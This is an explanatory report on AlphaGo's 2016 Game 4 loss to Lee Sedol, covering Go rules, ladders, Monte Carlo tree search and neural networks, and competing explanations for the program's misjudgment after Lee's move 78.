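# AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in Game 4 and the early blind spots of neural Go engines

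## How a neural Go engine chooses a move

Go is a two-player board game from China, and computers stayed weak at it long after they had overtaken people at draughts and chess. But in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee has won 18 world titles, by the count in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after misjudging one of his moves. From 2017, volunteers and companies built open programs based on the published designs of AlphaGo's successors. Some, most notably Leela Zero, reached professional strength while still misreading ladders, a kind of capture that people learn as beginners. Both failures stem from how these programs choose moves. Neural networks suggest candidate moves and judge positions, and a search combines the suggestions and judgements.

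### The rules, and one capture in particular

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and the group is then removed from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, and the opponent can capture it on the next turn unless its owner prevents it.

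The game ends when both players pass. Under the Chinese rules, which AlphaGo's matches followed, a player scores one point for every crossing that their stones occupy or surround. The surrounded crossings are called territory. White gets a bonus for moving second, usually 7.5 points. A weaker player can take Black with a handicap, which means placing extra stones before alternating play begins. Handicap stones also measure strength. The gap between two amateur ranks is the number of stones needed to make the game even, as *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012) explains.

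A ladder is a capture by repeated atari. In both diagrams below, X marks a black stone already on the board and O marks a white one. Odd numbers are Black's moves and even numbers are White's.

```
    No ladder breaker                White stone at F6

 7   .  .  .  .  . 13 15         7   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 6   .  .  .  .  9 12 14         6   .  .  .  .  9  O  .
 5   .  .  .  5  8 10 11         5   .  .  .  5  8 10  .
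 4   .  .  1  4  6  7  .         4   .  .  1  4  6  7  .
 3   .  X  O  2  3  .  .         3   .  X  O  2  3  .  .
 2   .  .  X  X  .  .  .         2   .  .  X  X  .  .  .
 1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .         1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
     A  B  C  D  E  F  G             A  B  C  D  E  F  G
```

On the left, White's stone at C3 starts with two liberties, C4 and D3. Black plays 1 at C4, putting the stone in atari. White extends to D3, giving the two stones liberties at D4 and E3. Black plays E3, atari again. White turns up to D4, Black blocks at D5, White turns right to E4, Black blocks at F4, and the pattern continues up the diagonal. Each white move raises the group from one liberty to two, and Black's reply reduces it to one again. At the edge, move 14 leaves the group with only the corner as a liberty, and Black plays there to capture all eight stones.

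On the right, White already has a stone at F6, which acts as a ladder breaker. The first nine moves are the same, but move 10 at F5 connects the running group to that stone. The group now has three liberties (G5, G6 and F7), so Black can't put it in atari. The chase has also left Black with stones that don't protect one another. A white move at D6 would put D5 and E6 in atari together, and Black could save only one of them.

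Misreading a ladder badly hurts either player. White loses one more stone with each attempt to escape a working ladder, and Black ends up with a ruined position after chasing White in a ladder that doesn't work.

The chase on this toy board lasts 15 moves. From the same point on a full board it lasts 63, and one white stone near the opposite corner reverses the result. In *ELF OpenGo*, a study of an open program from Facebook, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) note that the value of a ladder often depends on stones far from where it starts. People can read a ladder this long because it involves almost no decisions. They follow the diagonal by eye and look for a stone on it.

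### Networks and search

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves for a typical Go position and about 150 moves for a typical game, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. No computer can search every line of play, so a program has to skip most moves and stop searching most lines well before the end of the game.

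The policy network guides the choice of moves by taking the board as input and giving every legal move a probability, called its prior. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the search can stop before the final score. The 2016 AlphaGo used two separate networks, while later programs mostly use a single network with two outputs.

Monte Carlo tree search combines them. It grows a tree of variations from the current position, one playout at a time, and each playout follows the same four steps.

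1. Select. Starting from the position on the board, the search picks a move by a fixed rule, then picks a reply by the same rule, and goes on down until it reaches the edge of the tree it has built so far.
2. Expand. It adds a new position there, and the policy network supplies priors for the moves available in it. The 2016 AlphaGo waited until roughly 40 playouts had come the same way before adding the position, because running the network is slow.
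3. Evaluate. It estimates who will win from the position it has reached.
4. Back up. It carries that estimate back up the path, updating the average result and the visit count of every move along the way.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues preferred this to playing the move with the highest average evaluation, because a few outliers can inflate an average more easily than a visit count.

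The selection rule in step 1 matters most for what follows. At each position the search takes the move with the highest value of

```
Q + c · P · sqrt(N_parent) / (1 + N_move)
```

- Q is the average result of the playouts that have gone through this move, from the point of view of the player choosing it. In the 2016 AlphaGo it runs from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).
- P is the move's prior.
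- N_parent is the number of playouts that have gone on from this position through any move.
- N_move is the number that have gone through this one.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. AlphaGo used 5, and ELF OpenGo used 1.5.

Q favours moves that have done well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves with a high prior, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. Tian and colleagues point out that the search explores too little if c is too low, and covers too many moves to search deeply if c is too high.

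An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the prior steers the search. Suppose c = 5 and the position has an obvious move with a prior of 0.5 and a Q that stays at 0.4, a 70% chance of winning. The search hasn't yet tried another move, so it counts that move's Q as 0. If the untried move has a prior of 0.1, it gets its first playout after 7 playouts of the obvious move. With a prior of 0.001 it gets one after about 7,400, and with a prior of 0.0001 after about 650,000. For comparison, ELF OpenGo ran about 80,000 playouts in the 50 seconds it had per move against professionals. Even then, one playout reveals little about the move's strength. If the strong follow-up also has a low prior, the early evaluations are unfavorable, Q stays low, and the search puts the move off again.

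Chess programs used to work differently. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls that researchers of his generation grew up with minimax, a search that tries every move because a deep attack may hide behind a harmless-looking one. Monte Carlo tree search deliberately skips moves, and in Go it does far better. In the computer-go mailing list thread *mini-max with Policy and Value network*, one contributor worried that weighting the search by priors leaves a program "100% blind to something the policy network doesn't see". Strictly, that is an overstatement, because N_parent keeps growing and the search eventually tries any move with a prior above zero. But time is limited, and the program may well have to play before it tries a move with a tiny prior.

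### AlphaGo in 2016

Silver and colleagues trained the policy network on about 29 million positions from 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on KGS, an online Go server. The network learned to predict the human player's move, with a best accuracy of 57%. They then improved a copy of it through self-play, rewarding the winner's moves. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

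AlphaGo took its priors from the network that imitated people rather than from the stronger copy, because the program as a whole played better that way. Silver and colleagues guess that the imitating network worked better because people pick from a varied range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the copy to settle on one. So however much AlphaGo learned from self-play, it still began its search with the moves a good human amateur would consider first.

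Self-play did shape the value network. The team first trained it on the human games, but it memorised their results instead of learning to judge new positions. Its error was 0.37 on unseen positions and 0.19 on the ones it had trained on. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, which makes memorising easy. The team then trained the network on 30 million new positions, each from a different game that the improved copy played against itself. This brought the error to 0.234 on unseen positions and 0.226 on the training positions.

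AlphaGo did not rely on the value network alone to evaluate a position. It also ran a fast rollout, a quick game to the end in which a much simpler move-picker chose for both sides, and it gave the two answers equal weight:

```
V = 0.5 · v + 0.5 · z
```

Here v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of the rollout, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The move-picker took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, but predicted only 24% of human moves. It was crude, but it played to the end and counted the score. On a single machine, the version that combined v and z had an Elo rating (a scale of playing strength computed from results) of 2,890. Its rating was 2,416 with rollouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone.

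Mixing the two methods helped so much that it is good evidence they made different mistakes, though they could still have shared some. Gelly and colleagues had described the danger in rollouts four years earlier. A fixed move-picker that finds the best move in 90% of positions makes the same mistakes every time in the other 10%, so it can give bad evaluations that an opponent can exploit. Adding randomness to the moves, as AlphaGo's rollouts did, reduces the problem. But when one side has only one correct reply at every turn, a weak player choosing partly at random will usually miss one of them, and the rollout then ends with the wrong winner.

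In training, a win by half a point and a win by fifty both counted as +1. AlphaGo therefore gave up points freely when a simpler position looked safer, and it never played to increase its lead. It resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%.

The 2016 AlphaGo's networks received the board as a stack of 48 grids, most of which recorded facts such as the colour of each stone and the number of liberties of each group. Two of the grids held the output of a small conventional program that reads ladders. They marked the moves that would capture in a ladder and those that would escape from one, so AlphaGo did not have to learn ladders from scratch. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, used neither the ladder grids nor human games.

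In October 2015, a version of AlphaGo running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional on a scale that rises to 9. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, but Fan won two of the five informal games, which were played at a faster pace. The version that met Lee Sedol five months later was about three handicap stones stronger by DeepMind's own measurement.

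### What "superhuman" means

Every Go position has a true result, the one that perfect play by both sides would produce. The full board allows over 10^170 positions, so nobody can work out the true result for more than a small fraction of them. People therefore judge programs by their games. The researchers call a Go program "superhuman" if it beats the best human players almost every time. Tian and colleagues applied the word to ELF OpenGo because it won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30.

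Twenty wins out of twenty is strong evidence that a program usually beats such opponents, but it could still lose to them occasionally. A program that lost one game in ten would still win twenty in a row about 12% of the time.

Elo ratings have the same limit, and they can be misleading when a program's only opponents are earlier versions of itself, because the rating rises whenever a new version beats the one just before it. Tian and colleagues also ran a tournament among many versions of ELF OpenGo from different stages of its training. The tournament showed that the program got worse for part of its training, although the rating computed from neighbouring versions did not drop during that period.

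All these measures average over whatever positions happened to come up. In this report, a "blind spot" is a kind of position that a program gets wrong every time. A program may have one and still win nearly all its games, because opponents seldom reach that position or because it plays the other hundred moves well enough to recover. Its strength therefore doesn't show whether it has a blind spot, and checking for one is usually hard because the correct move isn't known. Ladders are an exception because nearly every move is forced, so anyone can play the chase out on a board and see whether the group escapes.

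## Game 4, 13 March 2016: move 78 and the collapse

Lee Sedol had already lost the match before the fourth game. AlphaGo had won on 9, 10 and 12 March, each time by Lee's resignation, and the third win decided the million-dollar prize. Lee played at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Each side had two hours of thinking time, then three 60-second overtime periods, and lost a period only by taking more than a minute over a move.

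The score was a surprise. Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian specialist in game-playing programs, had believed Lee would win, and Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, had thought the chances were even. Lee Sedol had told reporters that he expected to win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1 (NPR, 2016). He was judging by AlphaGo's games from five months earlier, which he thought were no better than an amateur's, according to The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, a summary of his later memoir. In *8 years later*, Lee recalls thinking that he had been invited to a casual experiment.

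People changed their minds about AlphaGo over the first three games. After the third, An Younggil, a professional Go player who wrote commentaries for the website Go Game Guru, and his colleague David Ormerod concluded that AlphaGo was stronger than any known human player.

### Territory first, then one big fight

Lee played White in Game 4, as he had in Game 2, and the first 11 moves of the two games were the same. He took territory along the edges and in the corners and let AlphaGo build a large sphere of influence across the top and centre. In this strategy, called *amashi*, a player takes secure points early, then invades or reduces whatever the opponent has built. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked American professional and the match's English-language commentator, compared Lee the next day to Honinbo Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master who specialised in amashi. Redmond thought Lee had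 been trying the plan since Game 2, taking profit for as long as he could and invading at the last minute, as his co-commentator Garlock (2016) relates in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*.

The plan made sense against AlphaGo, which was very good at accumulating small advantages, because an all-or-nothing fight over the centre gives fewer chances to do that. But the plan was risky, since a failed invasion usually loses the game.

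Lee, playing White, invaded between moves 40 and 48 with stones at the top and one in the centre at K13. AlphaGo answered on the right side at Q10, and the fighting there left three white stones (N9, N10 and N11) stranded in the centre, with four black stones between them and White's group on the right. AlphaGo then closed in from the left with L9 and K11. Lee probed the black wall on the far side of the centre with moves 72, 74 and 76, and AlphaGo answered without a mistake. Commentators had begun to think the game was lost for Lee when he played move 78 at L11.

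### Moves 78 to 92

The diagram shows the centre and right of the board, marked like the ladder diagrams, with AlphaGo as Black and Lee as White. Go coordinates skip the letter I.

```
14   .  .  .  .  X  O  O  .  .  .  .
13   .  .  O  .  .  X  O  .  .  .  .
12   .  . 82 81  X  X  O  .  .  .  .
11   . 92  X 78  X  O  X  O  O  O  .
10   X  . 79 91 80  O  X  X  X  O  .
 9   .  O  .  X  .  O 84 86 87 89  .
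 8   .  .  .  .  . 83 90 85 88  .  .
 7   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
     H  J  K  L  M  N  O  P  Q  R  S
```

Move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones, here K11 and M11. It had two liberties, L10 and L12, so AlphaGo could have put it in atari from either side. Instead, AlphaGo played move 79 at K10, which supported K11 but left both of the wedge's liberties open.

Lee's 80 at M10 extended his stranded column towards the wedge, so one more white stone at L10 would connect the two. AlphaGo gave atari with 81 at L12. Lee left the stone in atari and played 82 at K12, next to his stone at K13, putting pressure on both K11 and L12. The Go Game Guru commentary singled out 82 as a strong follow-up.

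AlphaGo blocked the column's way down the board with 83 at N8. Lee went around that stone with 84 at O9, which also took a liberty from the four black stones on the right. AlphaGo tried to contain him from further out with 85 at P8, and Lee put the four stones in atari with 86 at P9. Go Game Guru considered AlphaGo's replies after 79 reasonable up to this point.

AlphaGo then pulled the four stones out with 87 at Q9. Lee gave atari again at Q8, AlphaGo extended again to R9, and Lee's 90 at O8 split N8 from P8 and put P8 in atari. AlphaGo captured the wedge stone with 91 at L10, but by then White's column had broken out. Lee played 92 at J11, and commentators put him ahead.

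### The weak moves, and what the program's estimate was doing

AlphaGo's moves from 87 to 101 looked bad even to amateurs. It kept extending its trapped stones along the ninth line, reaching S9 at move 93 and the edge of the board at T9 at move 101. The group grew from four stones to eight, and Lee captured all eight at move 176. At move 97, AlphaGo placed a stone at C4, between two white stones in the opposite corner. Lee answered at C5, which put the stone in atari, and AlphaGo gained nothing from the exchange.

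Ormerod recognised these as typical mistakes of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. On the day of the game, Mile Gu, an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University, wrote an explanation that 9to5Google quoted. When every sensible move has a low chance of winning, he wrote, AlphaGo plays moves that would turn the game around unless the opponent finds the one right reply. C4 fits that description well. A professional finds such replies at a glance, so the moves only used up Black's remaining chances.

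During the game, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, posted that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79 but had registered it only around move 87. His posts, quoted by NPR, show that he was referring to the output of the value network, which put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. So the estimate stayed high throughout the sequence in which Lee's stones escaped, and AlphaGo's obviously bad moves began only when the estimate fell.

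AlphaGo's use of the clock is consistent with this account. It spent about a minute, its usual time, on its reply to the wedge and longer on move 87, according to a timing chart that a user posted on the forum Life in 19x19.

An Younggil called Black's 105, at L7, the final losing move, which implies that he still saw some chance for AlphaGo until then. AlphaGo played well tactically between 131 and 141 but couldn't catch up. The American Go E-Journal reported that Lee had used up his two hours and two of his three overtime periods, and played for nearly two hours on the last one, when a single slow move would have lost him the game on time. AlphaGo resigned after White 180, at K4. *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (Janjevic, 2016) puts the resignation about five hours into play. Reports from Seoul put the threshold for resigning at a 20% chance of winning, twice the figure in DeepMind's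 paper on the earlier version.

At the press briefing, Lee said he would never exchange the win for anything. The Korea Times report *I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world* (Lee and Park, 2017) also gives the DeepMind team's remarks. Hassabis said that AlphaGo had rated its position as very good in the middle of the game, and that Lee's play had then pressured it into mistakes. David Silver, who led the programming, said a program that learns for itself "may have holes in its knowledge", and that the team had needed a player of Lee's strength to find them. Silver described the risk fairly, but a single loss couldn't show how many such holes there were, or whether Lee could find this one again.

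### Did move 78 work?

The first reactions to move 78 were very positive. Gu Li, a top Chinese professional, called it a "divine move" and said he hadn't foreseen it. At the briefing, Redmond called it brilliant and said it would surprise most players.

Redmond went through the game with DeepMind's researchers that evening and again over breakfast, and by the next day he had changed his mind about move 78. Garlock writes that Redmond was now convinced the move "didn't actually work" but had somehow induced a fatal mistake.

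The argument is about one reply, L10. Within hours of the game, apetresc (2016) asked in the thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* what White could have done if AlphaGo had played there instead of at K10. Black at L10 puts the wedge stone in atari and takes the point where it would have connected to the white column.

An Younggil worked out what he thought was Black's strongest line. After L10, White cuts at J11 and Black answers at J10, followed by White G11, Black F10 and White K12. Black then plays the key move, G10, which guards against a cut further up at H14, one of the weaknesses Lee's earlier probes had left in the black wall. White can then capture the stone at K11, but it isn't enough.

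According to reports in the thread, several other professionals agreed. Kim Myungwan, who was commentating live for the American Go Association, found nothing that worked for White after L10, and neither did Zhang Dongyue in a video analysis. Cho Hyeyeon wrote that the wedge failed even with all of Black's weaknesses taken together.

They were contradicted by a rumour that Gu Li and Ke Jie, then the leading Chinese player, had found lines that favoured Lee. Solomon, another user in the same thread, located both men's video commentaries and reported that neither covered L10. If so, their praise doesn't contradict the refutation, because they hadn't looked at it.

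L10 would not necessarily have ended the game. Some amateurs in the thread thought White might still get a ko, a repeating capture that the players settle by making threats elsewhere. One passed on an analysis in which White gives up the centre, takes about ten points off Black's territory at the top and gains about fifteen on the right, leaving White in a difficult position but close enough to play on. L10 was also hard to see. An said he had missed it while watching live, so K10 was an understandable mistake for a professional.

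Hassabis's post points the same way as the professionals. To call 79 the mistake is to say that Black had something better.

KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2019 that is far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, later reached the same conclusion as the professionals. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review on the commercial analysis site AI Sensei, reports that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead in the continuation. The review is short and gives no variations or figures, and AI Sensei sells KataGo's analysis, so it deserves less weight than the variations that people published and others could check.

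The evidence suggests that move 78 fails against L10. No professional who examined that reply is on record with a way for White to come out ahead. If L10 works, the 70% estimate in Black's favour before move 79 may have been about right. AlphaGo's errors were playing K10 and then continuing to rate its position as good for another eight moves.

### Lee's own account

Lee never claimed much for the move, and the praise for it puzzled him. When a reporter asked about it after the game, he said, in a forum user's translation, that he had looked for another move and couldn't find one. He had expected to get more from the centre, and had begun to think he was going to lose again.

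Solomon first called the wedge a brilliant trick play, then took that back. A trick play passes up a better move in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake, and Lee had no better move. Every line lost against correct play, so it made sense to choose the one in which correct play was hardest to find.

Lee later gave a less innocent explanation in the memoir. He says that he won Game 4 with a move he would not have made against a human, meant to make the computer miscalculate, and that he felt afterwards as if he had cheated. The Blue Roof doesn't give the move's number, though it is hard to see which move he could mean other than 78. The two accounts are consistent if Lee was choosing among losing moves with AlphaGo in mind. During the game, commentators on the Korean channel Baduk TV had noticed that he was playing differently than he would against a person. According to The Asia Business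 Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he gave a third explanation on television in June 2020, that luck had been on his side.

Lee returned to the same hotel on 9 March 2026, for the tenth anniversary, to demonstrate a Go program for a start-up. He said people had moved from competing with AI to collaborating with it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. The next day, Hassabis (2026) marked the anniversary in *From games to biology and beyond* by celebrating a different move, AlphaGo's move 37 in Game 2.

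### Game 5

The last game would test whether Lee could win again. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in October, wrote DeepMind's commentary on it with access to the program's data. Fan (2016) suggests in *Game 5* that a second win might have meant Lee had found the key to beating AlphaGo. Lee asked to play Black, which was slightly worse according to AlphaGo's data, because he had already won with White. He again took territory early.

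In Game 5, AlphaGo briefly seemed to be collapsing again. At move 58 it made an exchange that let a group of its stones die, when many commentators had already found a better continuation. Hassabis called it a bad mistake. Redmond wondered whether the program had missed the "tombstone squeeze", a long capturing sequence that people learn as a single pattern. But AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed, and this time the estimate proved sound. Fan found no sign of the confusion that had appeared in Game 4's data. The lost stones still had some use, AlphaGo built a strong position along the bottom, and ten moves later its estimate was above 70%, rising to 92% by move 144. Lee resigned at move 280.

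Lee says in the memoir that he played Game 5 in a straightforward way because of how he felt about Game 4. If that is right, he didn't try to induce another miscalculation, and his defeat is only weak evidence that he couldn't have.

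## Why AlphaGo misjudged the position

AlphaGo failed in three ways in Game 4, and the causes may be different. It did not foresee Lee's wedge at move 78. It then answered at K10 instead of L10 and went on rating its position as good until move 87. Once its estimate had fallen, it played moves that even amateurs could see were bad. The tiny probability AlphaGo gave move 78 accounts fairly well for the first failure. It is also a popular explanation for the other two, but it has little to do with them.

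### The 1-in-10,000 figure

In a post after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same odds for AlphaGo's move 37 in Game 2. Google DeepMind repeats both estimates on its project page. In apetresc's forum thread about move 78, one contributor recalled an interview in which Hassabis said "less than 1 in 10,000", and guessed that the number was the policy network's output.

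AlphaGo took its priors from a network trained to predict human moves, so its prior for a move nearly equals its estimate of the probability that a person would play it. The two may differ because Silver and colleagues rescaled the network's probabilities before the search used them, which can somewhat raise or lower the priors of unlikely moves.

The selection rule shows how long such a prior delays a move. Suppose the search has sent every playout from a position through one favourite move, and another move is still untried. Let D be the amount by which the untried move's Q trails the favourite's. The untried move gets its first playout roughly when its bonus makes up the gap, that is, when c · P · sqrt(N) = D. The number of visits needed is therefore

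```
N = (D / (c · P))²
```

A D of 0.1 equals five percentage points of winning chance, because Q runs from −1 to +1. With that D and c = 5, the published setting for the version that beat Fan Hui, the search first tries a move with a prior of 0.01 after 4 visits, and one with a prior of 0.0001 after 40,000.

Even then, the first playout evaluates only the position right after the move. AlphaGo added a position to its tree, and could then compare the replies to it, only after about 40 playouts had reached it. If the move keeps trailing by 0.1, the search needs 1,600 times as many visits to give it a 40th playout as to give it a first.

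| Prior of the move | Visits before its first playout | Visits before its 40th playout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 6,400 |
| 0.0001 | 40,000 | 64 million |

These numbers are only illustrative. The gap D is invented, the version that played Lee may have used a different c, and a move that did well in its first few playouts would close the gap and need far fewer visits. The formula also omits the favourite's own bonus, which is large while visits are few. Including that bonus, with a prior of 0.5 for the favourite, delays the first playout from about 4 visits to 66, and from about 40,000 to 49,500.

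AlphaGo gave White's L11 a prior of 1 in 10,000, so its search had probably explored the move very little before Lee played it. But Move 37 had the same prior, and AlphaGo found and played it. The search can quickly shift playouts to an unlikely move if its early results are good.

Overlooking the wedge also did AlphaGo no direct harm. If L10 refutes the wedge, as the professionals who studied that reply concluded, then Black was doing well before move 78, and a search that skipped the wedge would still evaluate the position correctly.

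Lee's wedge was already on the board when AlphaGo chose move 79. Every playout started from a position that contained it, so the low prior probability AlphaGo had assigned to the wedge no longer had any effect and can't explain why AlphaGo rated K10 above L10.

### Could surprise have weakened the search?

The low prior might still have done harm indirectly. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo kept its search tree from one turn to the next. When the opponent moved, the program kept the branch for that move, with its statistics, and discarded the others. The match version also searched during the opponent's turn. So AlphaGo began its own turn with many playouts after an expected move, but it must have had very few after the wedge.

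The forum contributor who recalled the interview suspected that AlphaGo's analysis of the wedge was much weaker than usual because it rested almost entirely on the time AlphaGo spent after seeing the move. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lee said the machine had responded badly when he made an unexpected move.

AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so replying to Lee's unexpected move, where a person would usually have stopped to think. Silver and colleagues describe a rule for extending a search, but it applies when the move with the most visits isn't the move with the highest value, not when the opponent plays something unexpected. If the version that played Lee kept this rule, the ordinary thinking time suggests that K10 had both the most visits and the highest value, and that nothing in the search pointed to a problem.

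The shortage of stored playouts can't be the main explanation, though. AlphaGo ran a new search at moves 81, 83 and 85, each time building on what it had kept from the turn before, and its estimate stayed high. Another contributor to the thread agreed, inferring from the delay until move 87 that thinking longer at move 79 probably wouldn't have helped because the problem was too deep in the search tree.

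### The case for a value network error

Low priors on later moves could explain why AlphaGo played K10. To reject K10, the search had to find the moves that let White's stranded column escape, including M10, K12 and O9. If the policy network gave some of those moves low priors, the search may have spent its minute on lines where White went wrong. K12 is a reasonable candidate for a low prior, since the Go Game Guru commentators singled it out as a strong move. But DeepMind's figure covers only move 78, so this is a guess.

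A low prior is less likely to have hidden Black's correct answer, L10, because it puts the wedge stone in atari, and players look at atari first. Two amateurs in the thread found it odd that An Younggil had missed L10, since the two ataris were the first moves they thought of. A network trained on millions of amateur moves should have given both a fair share of the probability. If it did, the search examined L10 and still preferred K10, so the evaluations were wrong.

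The value network is the most obvious possible cause. A search averages the network's evaluations over many positions, and averaging cancels errors only if they are independent. If the errors in 10,000 evaluations are independent, their average is typically off by a hundredth as much as a single evaluation. But nearly all the positions that follow K10 contain the same complicated fight in the centre. If the network overrates Black's side of that fight by the same amount each time, the average is wrong by that amount, however many playouts the search runs.

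The value network's training makes a shared error of this kind plausible. Silver and colleagues define a position's value as the expected result if a particular player chooses every move for both sides. For the value network, that player was the policy network that had improved through self-play, choosing moves without search. If this network usually missed White's follow-ups in positions like this one, Black would have won most games from those positions, and the value network would have learned to rate Black as ahead.

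The policy network and the value network could therefore have had the same gap, because the self-play version started as a copy of the network that supplied the priors. If both versions of the policy network undervalued a kind of move, the search would rarely consider it, and the value network would rate the positions before it as though the move didn't exist. So a low prior on some later move and a bad evaluation could both be effects of one weakness in the policy network.

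AlphaGo's fast rollouts supplied half of each evaluation, but they were unlikely to correct the value network's error here. Silver and colleagues themselves write that rollout-based evaluation "is frequently inaccurate", and White's escape after K10 needed the kind of exact sequence that the rollouts' crude move selection gets wrong.

The best evidence for a value network error is how long the misjudgment lasted. By move 85, Lee's moves at 78, 80, 82 and 84 were already on the board, so the search no longer had to find them. If unexplored moves had been the whole problem, AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances should have dropped a little as each one appeared. Hassabis reported that the estimate stayed high and then fell sharply around move 87, just after Lee had put four black stones in atari. Perhaps the breakout was not close enough for the search to play it to the end until then.

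Nobody knows how good Black's position really was at each of these moves. Commentators did not put White ahead until move 92, and An thought the final losing move came as late as 105. If the DeepMind team and the professionals are right about L10, AlphaGo's 70% estimate after K10 was too high by an unknown amount.

### Search traps

David Ormerod believed the cause was a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, though he noted that nobody had yet published an analysis of AlphaGo's play from moves 79 to 87. This kind of search is meant to prune lines that look irrelevant, so a very specific line that decides the game can end up "off the search radar". AlphaGo's search postponed unlikely moves rather than removing them, but with only a minute to search, the effect could be much the same.

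Suppose, for example, that Black plays a move that White can answer in 20 ways. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), Black stands at +0.5 after 19 of the answers and at −0.8 after the other one. A minimax search values Black's move at −0.8, a 10% chance of winning, because White will pick the best answer. A Monte Carlo search that has so far spread its playouts evenly across the answers values the move at their average, +0.435, or about a 72% chance of winning.

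The selection rule normally corrects this. It favors replies that are good for White, so once the strong answer shows good results, it gets more playouts and the average falls. But the strong answer may show good results only if White also finds the next three moves. If each of the four necessary moves gets 5% of the playouts that reach its position, only one playout in 160,000 follows the whole line. The other playouts through the strong answer make it look bad for White, so the search does not give it more.

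Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman had studied a simpler version of the problem in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010). They looked at "search traps", positions in which one wrong move gives the opponent a forced win within a few moves. These traps were surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmasters' games. Minimax found them easily, but Monte Carlo search often missed them and kept searching deep into lines that a short reply refuted. They thought shallow traps were unlikely in Go, which would help explain why Monte Carlo search had worked so much better there.

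The position after move 78 matches their definition only loosely. White needed more than a few accurate moves to break out, and AlphaGo played on for almost another hundred moves before resigning. Ramanujan and his colleagues also tested a search without neural networks, whereas AlphaGo had a value network, partly so that it could detect danger without playing every line to the end. If that network had rated the positions along White's line correctly, the first few playouts there would have returned bad results for Black, and the search would have run more of them. So Ormerod's explanation is incomplete unless the value network was wrong, or at least the evaluation detected the danger very late.

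One contributor to apetresc's thread made a more basic complaint, that AlphaGo didn't read at all, because reading means following every unclear move to a decision, while Monte Carlo search samples some lines and leaves gaps. Another answered that by this definition people don't read either, which is fair, given that a professional commentator missed L10. But the AlphaGo described in the 2016 paper did lack a separate routine for checking a local fight to its end, apart from the small ladder-reader that supplied two of its input grids. For everything else, it depended on the networks, the rollouts and the search all being right.

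### What DeepMind confirmed

In a post during the game, Hassabis confirmed when the error happened but did not say what caused it. Afterwards he wrote that Lee had "pressured #AlphaGo into a mistake" that it couldn't recover from, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* (2016).

A contributor to the forum thread noticed that Hassabis no longer mentioned move 79 and thought this was good public relations, since he had praised Lee throughout the match. That may be right. Another objected to the word "pressured", because a program doesn't feel pressure and would probably repeat its mistake if Lee repeated his moves. In plainer terms, Lee steered the game into positions where AlphaGo's evaluations were unreliable. AlphaGo ran many playouts in parallel, so two searches of the same position wouldn't have been identical, but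 an error in the networks would have been present in every search.

David Silver came closest to naming a cause when he spoke of holes in the program's knowledge. beSUCCESS, a Korean news site for start-ups, reported a fuller version of his remark, in which he said it was "hard to say when and where" they would occur, but that a strong player might be able to push the program into one. He added that weaknesses are hard to find "from internal evaluations alone".

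Silver's phrase "holes in its knowledge" suggests a fault in what the networks had learned more than a shortage of search time, although he didn't say which network he meant. His point about internal evaluations follows from how self-play works. If neither side plays a certain kind of move, the positions after it rarely arise, and the program learns little about them. A test match against an earlier version won't reveal the gap if that version avoids the same moves.

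Silver spoke within hours of the game, before the team had examined it properly. Fan, who later saw the program's data, wrote that AlphaGo had been "confused" in Game 4. This supports the view that something went wrong inside the program's evaluation, but it doesn't identify the cause. Outsiders claimed that low priors hid Lee's follow-ups, that the value network misjudged the centre, and that the search dropped a decisive line, but these claims remained inferences.

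### The bad moves from 87 to 101

AlphaGo's moves after its estimate fell have a different explanation. Its goal did not include keeping the score close in a loss, so it could play the moves Mile Gu described, which work only if the opponent misses the one correct reply.

The averaging in the search makes such moves look better than they are. Suppose every sensible move leaves Black with a 25% chance of winning, while another move makes a crude threat. If White answers the threat, Black's chance drops to 20%, and if White overlooks it, Black's chance jumps to 90%. Against a professional, who will certainly answer, the threat is the worse choice. But the search averages over White's replies, so it rates the threat above 25% if White overlooks it in more than about 7% of the playouts. The program had no separate estimate of Lee's skill that would have shown how unlikely he was to make that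 mistake.

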